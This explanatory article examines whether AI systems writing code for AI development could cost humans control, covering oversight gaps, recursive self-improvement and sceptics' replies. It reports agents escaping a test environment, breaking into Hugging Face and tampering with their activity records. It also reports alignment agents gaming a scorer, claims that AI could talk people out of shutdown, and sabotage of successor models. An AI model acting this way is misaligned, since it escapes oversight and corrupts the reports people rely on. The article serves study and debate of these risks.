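# Whether AI systems writing their own code could lead to loss of human control over AI development

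## How AI models are built and what "writing its own code" means

Several AI companies now have AI systems write much of their new code, some of which goes into building the next AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its newly accepted code in May 2026. Some researchers and company leaders fear that people will gradually stop understanding and directing how AI gets made, or that only a handful of people will still direct it. Others reply that code is the least decisive part of the work, and that automation can also make the work easier to monitor. They disagree partly because nobody has measured some of the relevant facts well yet, and partly because people use the phrase "AI writing its own code" for at least four different things. The phrase also suggests a program opening its own source file and improving itself,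 which isn't how these systems work.

### What a model is made of

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers called weights. The program sets out the steps for multiplying and adding these numbers. The model takes in text as numbers, does this arithmetic, and produces a score for every word fragment that might come next. The program is similar from one model to the next. What a model knows, how it answers an angry customer and whether it can find a bug depend overwhelmingly on the weights.

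Nobody types the weights in. They start out random, and a training program then adjusts them. It feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how poorly the model predicted what came next, and nudges each weight in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form, one nudge to a single weight *w* is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that engineers choose. The training program repeats this over trillions of word fragments. That long first stage, pre-training, yields a model that can continue a text plausibly. Post-training then makes further adjustments, partly from example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, another program scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored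 well. Coding agents come out of this second stage. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little prompting, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so writing code does not change the agent itself. An agent with access to a copy of its own weights could in principle overwrite them, but researchers can make only narrow edits that way, because nobody knows which of the billions of numbers to change to get a generally better model. The practical way to change a model is to train it, which requires programs that collect and filter the data, score the model's attempts, calculate the adjustments to the weights, test the result and keep thousands of chips busy. An agent that writes code can affect the next model by working on those programs.

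### Six phases of the work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to list everything that people at a leading AI company do to produce a model. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a United States database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, partly because a task like writing code for experiments would appear under several stages. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since adopted the scheme to classify what its researchers ask coding agents to do, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) briefly explains each heading.

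Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models). Code plays a small part, mostly in scripts that collect earlier results for whoever is choosing. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced. Designing means coming up with research ideas and writing engineering specifications. Code is used at this stage for quick prototypes to test whether an idea is worth a proper experiment.

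Most of the code is in the building phase, which produces the training program, the datasets and the scripts that clean them, the programs that score attempts in reinforcement learning, and the tests for the finished model. A small edit to a scoring program can change the model substantially, because the scores determine which way training adjusts the weights.

Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines at once, and parts of it fail. Epoch divides this phase into monitoring and recovering runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the finished model available to customers. The code for this phase consists of launch scripts, settings files, alarms and restart routines. People also intervene during a large run, often by rule of thumb, so some of the decisions that shape the model's weights are made after training has started.

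Analysis code computes the test scores and draws the charts. A bug in it changes what people believe about the model but not the model's weights. When people are deciding whether to release the model, this can be just as serious as a bug that changes the weights. Communicating means passing on findings, feedback and decisions. It involves little code beyond the tools that assemble reports, but people read those reports when deciding what to work on next.

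### One edit, from script to model

In a hypothetical example, a company has collected a billion web pages to train its next model. Much of the web is junk, and a model trained on junk writes worse, so a script filters the pages before training. An engineer notices that scraped price lists are getting through and asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the script, looks at a few hundred of the bad pages, and adds a rule to drop any page where more than a fifth of the characters are digits. It tests the script on a sample, finds that the price lists are gone, and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review and merging.

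The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the company accepts it. A colleague reads the twelve new lines, thinks the rule looks sensible, sees that the automatic checks pass, and approves the change. It is now merged code, part of the shared codebase that everyone at the company works from. AI systems have started doing some of this review too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged.

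The rule removes the price lists, but it also removes tens of thousands of hospital and pharmacy pages, because tables of drug doses are full of digits too. Neither the agent nor the colleague had any particular reason to check for those pages. A month later, the company starts training a model on the filtered text. The training program works as it always does, but children's doses hardly appear in the text, so very little in the training adjusts the weights towards getting them right. The finished model discusses medicines as fluently as the old one but gets more doses wrong.

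Nobody wrote a line about medicine. The agent that added the rule is unchanged, and the new model contains no line where an engineer could look up the mistake. To find it, someone has to test the model on doses, notice the drop in performance, suspect the data, and trace the problem to twelve lines among thousands of other changes. Fixing it means restoring the pages and training again. Whether a real model would get noticeably worse would depend on how much dosing information survived elsewhere in the data, and developers often can't tell without training the model and checking. Deliberate improvements reach new models the same way, and most edits of this kind presumably do some good.

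### Four things people mean by the phrase

AI-written code is program text that an AI system produced and people or companies accepted into use, whether or not a person read it. Very often it is ordinary software. An AI company needs billing systems, web pages and phone apps like any other firm, and an agent that repairs a broken export button does not affect the next model's weights. Headline figures tend to combine this kind of code with code used to train models. Anthropic's 80% figure covers all merged code, and the company does not say how much of that code went into products and how much into training.

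AI systems also write code for AI development, as in the data-filter case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* says the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, and calls the model "instrumental in creating itself". The early versions helped people fix and operate the systems around the model, but the released model's weights still came from training, not from the model rewriting its own source.

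An AI system that runs a research project takes a question, proposes experiments, writes the code, carries out the experiments, reads the results and chooses what to try next. OpenAI says that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The June 2026 Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes a smaller case, in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent speed up the training of Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as a 2019 model. Karpathy's own work had brought the training time down to just over two hours. In a week the agent cut it to one hour and 39 minutes through changes such as choosing better starting values and widening the stretch of text the model attends to. None of the changes was especially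 novel, but Karpathy had missed them. However, he had picked the goal, and Nanochat is much smaller than frontier models.

Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The successor would then do the same, and so on. This would require automating every task in the chain, including awkward ones like negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The Hindustan Times article said in June that no AI model could yet build its own successor, and OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

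News coverage conflates these meanings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) first draws a useful distinction between AI "coding its own products" and AI "building itself", but then applies the term recursive self-improvement to AI merely "contributing to speeding up" AI research. A coding agent that fixes a data filter contributes to speeding up AI research, but this is far from building a successor by itself.

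Epoch's scale for automation runs from 0, where people use no AI for a task, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Anthropic uses this scale to rate its own research and development. In August 2026, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the work and at level 5 in none of the areas measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 would require the system to spot a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Reaching level 5 on one task would still fall short of full recursive self-improvement, which requires level 5 on every task.

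### Oversight, and two ways of losing control

The dosing error got through even though a person had approved the change, so being in charge must mean more than giving approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research and development as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the results they want. A reviewer who approves code she can't follow is exercising control without understanding. A researcher who sees what is wrong with a training run but can't persuade anyone to stop it understands the problem but lacks control.

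What matters to Chan and colleagues is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools available, from the amount of oversight needed and the amount done. A company can have plenty of capacity and leave it unused because checking takes time and money or because people are careless. The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done can also widen without anyone getting worse at their work. If agents submit ten times as many changes as people used to and the same reviewers keep reading at the same pace, more oversight is needed but no more gets done. The size of the gap at any moment is harder to measure because people disagree about how much oversight is worth the time and money, so Chan and colleagues look at changes in the amount needed rather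 than its absolute level.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems or their development. A wide oversight gap makes this more likely, but a company can have a gap and still be in control. The company with the bad filter, for example, could still find the fault, restore the pages and retrain. It would have lost control if it could no longer do so, for instance because nobody there understood the process well enough or because the systems resisted correction. Anthropic describes one way this might happen. Today's models show occasional misalignment, a lasting difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. If models build their successors, such faults could grow more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control of the systems.

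In that scenario, control goes to the AI systems or to nobody. In another, it goes to a few people. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI research comes to need far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could end up with "a handful of humans" who face few checks inside or outside the company. The AI systems in this case may do exactly what they are told, but only the people at the top can still stop or redirect them. Fixing misalignment would not help everyone else, and might well strengthen the few, who could then rely on the systems to carry out any order. Both kinds of loss can also occur together if the few in charge base their decisions on reports that AI systems write and nobody else is left to check.

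## The case that humans could lose control

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He was in favour of building one. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early, and he thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good wrongly forecast that somebody would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century, a prediction the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on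 the Singularity*.

Good's proviso has a problem, because people who need a machine's advice on how to control it are badly placed to judge that advice. Today's systems fall short of Good's definition, and their output is code, test results and reports, but the people who receive it have much the same difficulty judging it.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make current models possible, called AI systems that write and run their own programs a serious worry in an interview with Scott Pelley, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). He said one way such systems might escape control is by "writing their own computer code to modify themselves". When Pelley asked why they would want to take over, Hinton answered, "I'm not saying it will happen."

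Taken literally, the warning doesn't fit today's agents, whose weights normally stay fixed while they write code. But Hinton said earlier in the interview that people designed only the learning algorithm, which then produced networks that nobody fully understands. If agents write the training code, they take over some of that design work.

Hinton has since endorsed this indirect version in a paper he published with 21 co-authors on 28 September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when AI systems do the research behind their successors. His co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. So senior people at two of the companies automating this research agree that it could end in a loss of control.

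### The argument, premise by premise

None of these people sets the whole argument out as a list. Put together from what they and others have written, it goes like this:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI development.
2. Their output grows faster than people can check it.
3. Some faults in that output go unnoticed, and some of those shape the next model.
4. Competition keeps developers from slowing down until the checking catches up.
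5. So people come to approve work that they can no longer correct.

The least disputed part of the case is that AI systems will do a growing share of AI development. Chan, Winter and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work: it happens almost entirely on computers, success is often easy to measure, a company that automates it gains on its rivals, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems take on months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish.

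Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If review takes a tenth of the time needed for a change, and agents do everything else instantly, the company can make changes at most ten times faster.

A bottleneck becomes a gap in oversight only if a company decides to merge code that no one has read. If it waits for its reviewers, it moves at their speed, but someone reads everything. The company could also hand the checking to AI. Dawn Song, another of the 22 co-authors, told the Wall Street Journal that people can no longer monitor the work of AI agents without AI, as Jeong (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a Korean news article. If AI could do this reliably, people's reading speed would matter much less. But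 Song and her co-authors call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

People who make this case cite competition as the reason companies won't wait. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who expects people to become the bottleneck once AI can run complete research cycles, and who adds that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Anthropic thinks that slowing down would probably be good if everyone did it, but that a company pausing alone would mainly change who leads. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever kept going while others paused could take the lead. Anthropic knows these pressures first-hand, but the reasoning is also convenient for a company that would rather carry on. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers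 verifiably did the same.

The premise about faults assumes that a reviewer misses a mistake and that the mistake then survives testing and affects the next model's weights. Many bugs never get that far, because the program crashes or somebody notices a strange result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that developers may never detect some of those that do. These can be honest mistakes, as with the filter that removed the dosing pages. Chan, Winter and colleagues also worry about sabotage, in which a misaligned system would "poison" the development of its successors.

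The last step follows from the other four, and it depends on how much control human approval provides. In 2024, a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An engineer can arguably meet the approval requirement without understanding the change, but Bodkin and colleagues call such approval "meaningless".

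### The fast route: recursive self-improvement

These premises could lead to a loss of control in two ways, which depend to different degrees on how the technology develops. In the fast one, AI systems speed up their own development until people can't follow it. Chan, Winter and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years to make. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces still better systems, and the cycle repeats.

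They estimate its size from tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on research tasks with runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The team allows for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, against the thousands of researchers whom leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models.

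A huge workforce doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. The team uses a standard economic model of innovation to weigh one against the other:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software provides more researchers or more capable ones. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

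Historical data on three subfields of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assuming that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, the team calculates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Checks that take a fixed amount of time would become a much weaker means of control. If a company spent two months examining a new model while its automated researchers carried on, the research would advance as far as it does in twenty months at today's pace.

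The numbers are less certain than the mechanism. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval around *r* extends below 1, where there would be no acceleration. The data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. The 17-month figure doesn't account for limits on compute and data, tasks that AI can't do, or training runs that can take three months or more. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge all this, and judge that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

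### The slow route: delegation without understanding

The slow route works even if *r* is below 1. Suppose a company's engineers can understand any change its agents propose, but have time to read only 100 a day carefully. The agents submit 100 a day at first. They never get any better, but the company keeps adding more of them, so submissions grow by 10% a month. After a year the agents submit about 314 changes a day, and the engineers read roughly a third. After two years the agents submit about 985, and the engineers read about a tenth.

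Bodkin and colleagues think real AI companies are heading this way. They expect the volume of output to threaten human oversight long before AI produces work that experts couldn't follow. At first, people skip reviewing the code because they're busy. Later, they may be unable to review it properly even with more time, because the engineers who knew the system have left or forgotten the details, and new ones never learned them. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly write that people could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems.

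Some staff describe the beginnings of this. An Anthropic employee wrote of days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. These remarks show that this happens to some people, but not how common it is or whether anyone has lost the ability to check the code when it matters.

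Proving that an intelligence explosion is impossible would therefore answer only half the case. But the slow route has its own weakness, because it leaves time to react. A company that notices the gap has months or years to hire reviewers, run fewer agents or merge less code. The gap will keep widening only if the company keeps choosing not to do these things. The slow version therefore depends heavily on the premise about competition, which is a prediction about how companies behave. If companies slowed down even when doing so hurt them, that would count against the premise.

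### Who expects what

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement doesn't come from adding data and compute, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the second, AI does much of the development work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, the pace depends largely on available compute, and people mostly oversee and verify.

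Anthropic discusses loss of control only under the third future. For the second, it worries more about misuse, such as mass surveillance and tailored propaganda. Yet people could also lose control gradually in the second future, because they can go on choosing directions and judging results while understanding less and less of what lies behind those results. Anthropic does say that people would have to build systems to verify AI's output, but it doesn't say what happens if the output grows faster than those systems improve. It is also unsure how the third future would turn out. Models might be well aligned and solve safety problems that people haven't, might be wise enough to stop, or might pass on growing faults. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build tools to tell which of these is happening.

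The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks that loss of control is already part of the companies' announced plans. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), she argues that automating AI development "necessarily" means less human oversight, because there aren't enough people to watch all the agents the companies want to run. She imagines a head of research who reads an AI-written report on the next generation of models and finds another on the desk before finishing it. According to a summary written by an AI system that nobody quite trusts, two years of work has taken two weeks. Piper gives next spring as the date for the plan, but the OpenAI post she quotes sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

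Piper is right that the companies intend to give people a smaller part in the work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both say. But neither plans to lose the ability to stop or correct its systems, and the essay's title equates that loss with a smaller human role. A factory owner who replaces a night shift with machines may or may not keep a way to turn them off.

Researchers are worried but divided. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025, and report that 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, working from a chart in the same study, count only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The counts may differ because Claude classified the answers for the charts. These 25 people can't represent the whole profession. Field's team did not choose the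 182 researchers it invited at random, and those who already took the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept.

In 17 of the interviews, researchers feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. In 16, they doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical limits. At least eight researchers must have expressed both views. One of them, at a leading AI company, objected to the "all or nothing" picture and expected gradual change. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies attributed this difference to having watched progress up close. More sceptical participants said that companies which depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate.

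The computer scientist Paul Christiano long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and has joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk.

### From weak oversight to lost control

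Together, the five premises imply a wide oversight gap, but not yet a loss of control. A company whose staff no longer understand their own training code could still switch off the agents, go back to last year's model and pay people to relearn the system. Humans would lose control only if something prevented this, either AI systems that act against their developers' intentions and defeat attempts to correct them, or human decisions that can't be reversed.

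Chan, Winter and colleagues stress the danger from the systems themselves. They point to an incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. They warn that more capable agents might keep running on outside machines where their operators can't reach them. CBS News' Pelley asked Hinton why people couldn't just turn the systems off, and Hinton answered that the systems would be very good at talking people out of it. All of this requires systems that resist correction, which the five premises don't imply, since an agent can write buggy code without trying to stop anyone from fixing it.

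Even if AI systems didn't resist correction, humans could lose control by making decisions they can't reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights can't get the copies back. A company or government could also come to rely on AI systems so completely that the off switch would still work, but using it would do more damage than anyone in charge would accept. Whether that counts as losing control is partly a question of definition, because it depends on how much damage a correction would have to do before people should stop calling it possible.

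Most of the rest can be measured. Companies can measure how much of the work AI does, how much of its output people read carefully and how many faults get past review. Researchers can narrow the estimates of *r*. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether people could still correct the work, because a team that merely approves its code can produce the same records as one that understands it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest having the people responsible explain a piece of work to an auditor without AI help.

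## The case that people stay in control

Most people who reject this argument accept its first premise, that AI systems do a growing share of AI development, but expect people to stay in charge anyway. Some point out that people still make the important decisions, or that writing code was never what held AI back. Others think automation can make oversight easier, or that programmers have handed work to machines before without coming to harm. These reasons are largely independent, so rebutting one does not rebut the others.

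### People still make the decisions

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that agents carry out much of its research, but its researchers direct the work by setting priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents can submit thousands of changes, but someone still has to commit the chips for a large training run and decide to release a new model to customers. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI could also still stop its systems this summer, when it paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

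METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. It found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

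The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people would keep a role even if AI could do every task by itself. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argues that people can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, but that essential work remains between the tasks and is hard to write down. He calls the resulting human bottleneck "a good thing". He thinks people needn't take part in every task as long as they can check the process at enough points and companies invest in understanding it.

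All of this describes the present, and Anthropic has some evidence that AI is getting better at the judgment people still supply. The company deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had chosen a step that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models are improving, but the result doesn't show that they judge as well as researchers do.

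People can also keep the authority to make a decision but lose the ability to make it well, like the head of research in Piper's essay who can't keep up with the AI-written reports. Faster development makes this worse because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), shorter cycles leave less time to verify a new model before it helps build the next one.

Narayanan makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which he thinks people could lose control of the process. He would rather regulate that loop than the amount of compute a company uses. OpenAI also says that whether to pursue full recursive self-improvement must depend on its ability to preserve human control. Few people dispute that humans make the main decisions today. The disagreement is about whether companies will keep humans in that role once human decision-making is the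 main thing slowing them down.

### Code was never the main limit

A researcher who wants to improve a model has to decide what to try, write the code, wait for chips, run the experiment and interpret the result. Writing the code is often the easy part, and Amdahl's law limits how much a company gains from speeding up that one step. If coding takes a fifth of the time needed to produce a new model, agents that did it instantly would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

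OpenAI accepts much of this. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and it says compute is another limit that may matter more as others disappear. Data could be a limit too. AI systems can invent maths problems and train on the ones with verified answers. But according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), AI will probably need new approaches before it can learn as much from as few examples as people do.

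The futurist Ramez Naam bases his scepticism on a similar distinction in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects superhuman AI in fields where a machine can generate endless practice and mark it almost perfectly, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. Other parts of programming, including understanding what people want, are harder to mark. Naam also reads OpenAI's figures as showing that agents work reliably on their own only on short research tasks. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, but he doubts that its developers will lose control of it.

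Narayanan focuses more on what happens after the code is written. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued that people should think of AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. In 2026 he pointed to software companies as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to grow dramatically once AI wrote nearly all the code. He says many companies have since reached that point and release software somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether users are much better off. He also warns that researchers can each get more done while their field slows down, especially if they all consult similar models and end up with similar ideas.

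Anthropic answers that this gives too much weight to brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people who focus on choosing them and leave the rest to Claude can each direct far more research than before. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise assumes that much of AI research is software engineering.

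People also disagree about how much AI research resembles mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it does, because researchers can check the results and AI systems can practise thousands of times. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises both positions and says that time will show which is right.

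METR has the most recent evidence, which favours Anthropic because METR's researchers found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this finding. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

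The sceptics' arguments are mostly about how quickly AI could improve itself. If they are right, a sudden loss of control is less likely, but people could still lose control gradually. A company might gain little speed from handing its coding to AI and still lose the hands-on knowledge that, as Chan and colleagues warn, researchers need to spot errors. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan himself said that AI counts as normal technology unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

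### Automation can make oversight easier

Chan and colleagues, who warn about the oversight gap, also list ways automation could narrow it. Agents leave extensive logs, often including their written reasoning, so an auditor can reconstruct an agent's week in more detail than a person's. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would find unacceptable. Researchers who no longer write routine code can spend the time on checking, although Chan and colleagues note that researchers could instead spend it making models more capable. More capable AI systems might also make fewer mistakes than people.

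AI systems could also help invent better methods of oversight. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that automated researchers could do a great deal of the work of testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI. Anthropic has twice had Claude agents do alignment research, the study of how to prevent misalignment.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the first project in April, the company asked whether language models could help to align themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents a problem that stands in for people supervising machines smarter than they are. A weak model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. The task is to train a stronger model on those flawed labels so that it performs as well as if all the labels had been right. In the main test,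 the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success like this:

gap recovered = (new score − weak model's score) ÷ (best score − weak model's score)

The best score is the stronger model's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the best score were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

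Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents came up with their own ideas, tested them and shared their findings, and they recovered 97% within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers were adjusting other people's methods and had far fewer hours. It is little evidence of what people could have invented with the same time and computing power.

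Some of the agents also cheated. The scoring system didn't limit how many times they could submit answers, so an agent could change its answer to one test question, see whether the score went up, and work out the correct answer. On the programming problems, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

The agents' best method also worked on maths and programming problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect the cause was a poor setup rather than a fundamental limit, though they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit quirks of the data and models they were working with.

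In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the approach in August on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the designers wanted). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. The agents proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, sent the model to a separate program for scoring and tried again. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers or training on the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

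The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with sycophancy the lowest and reward hacking the highest. On the hidden tests, the top method for each fault beat the untreated model in all ten cases, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports 85% for the agents and 20% for people. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. Each person submitted an idea without seeing a score and couldn't improve it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck.

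One smaller experiment comes closer to the problem of controlling a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If this works more generally, a company could use a model it already trusts to help correct the next one. But Chen and colleagues measured only those ten faults and didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

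The two studies also give mixed evidence on how much these agents need human guidance. In the April study, the agents did much better when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they crowded into a few popular approaches, much as Narayanan fears human researchers will. In the August study, starting them from human ideas made no measurable difference. But the August agents could draw on a survey of earlier research, and their tasks were different, so the studies don't settle whether human direction matters in general. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

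Critics also expect problems with the scoring. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of questions that no test can score, such as whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. People have to judge the answers, and training agents to satisfy these reviewers tends to leave the mistakes they are least likely to catch. The agents may also make errors unlike human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate.

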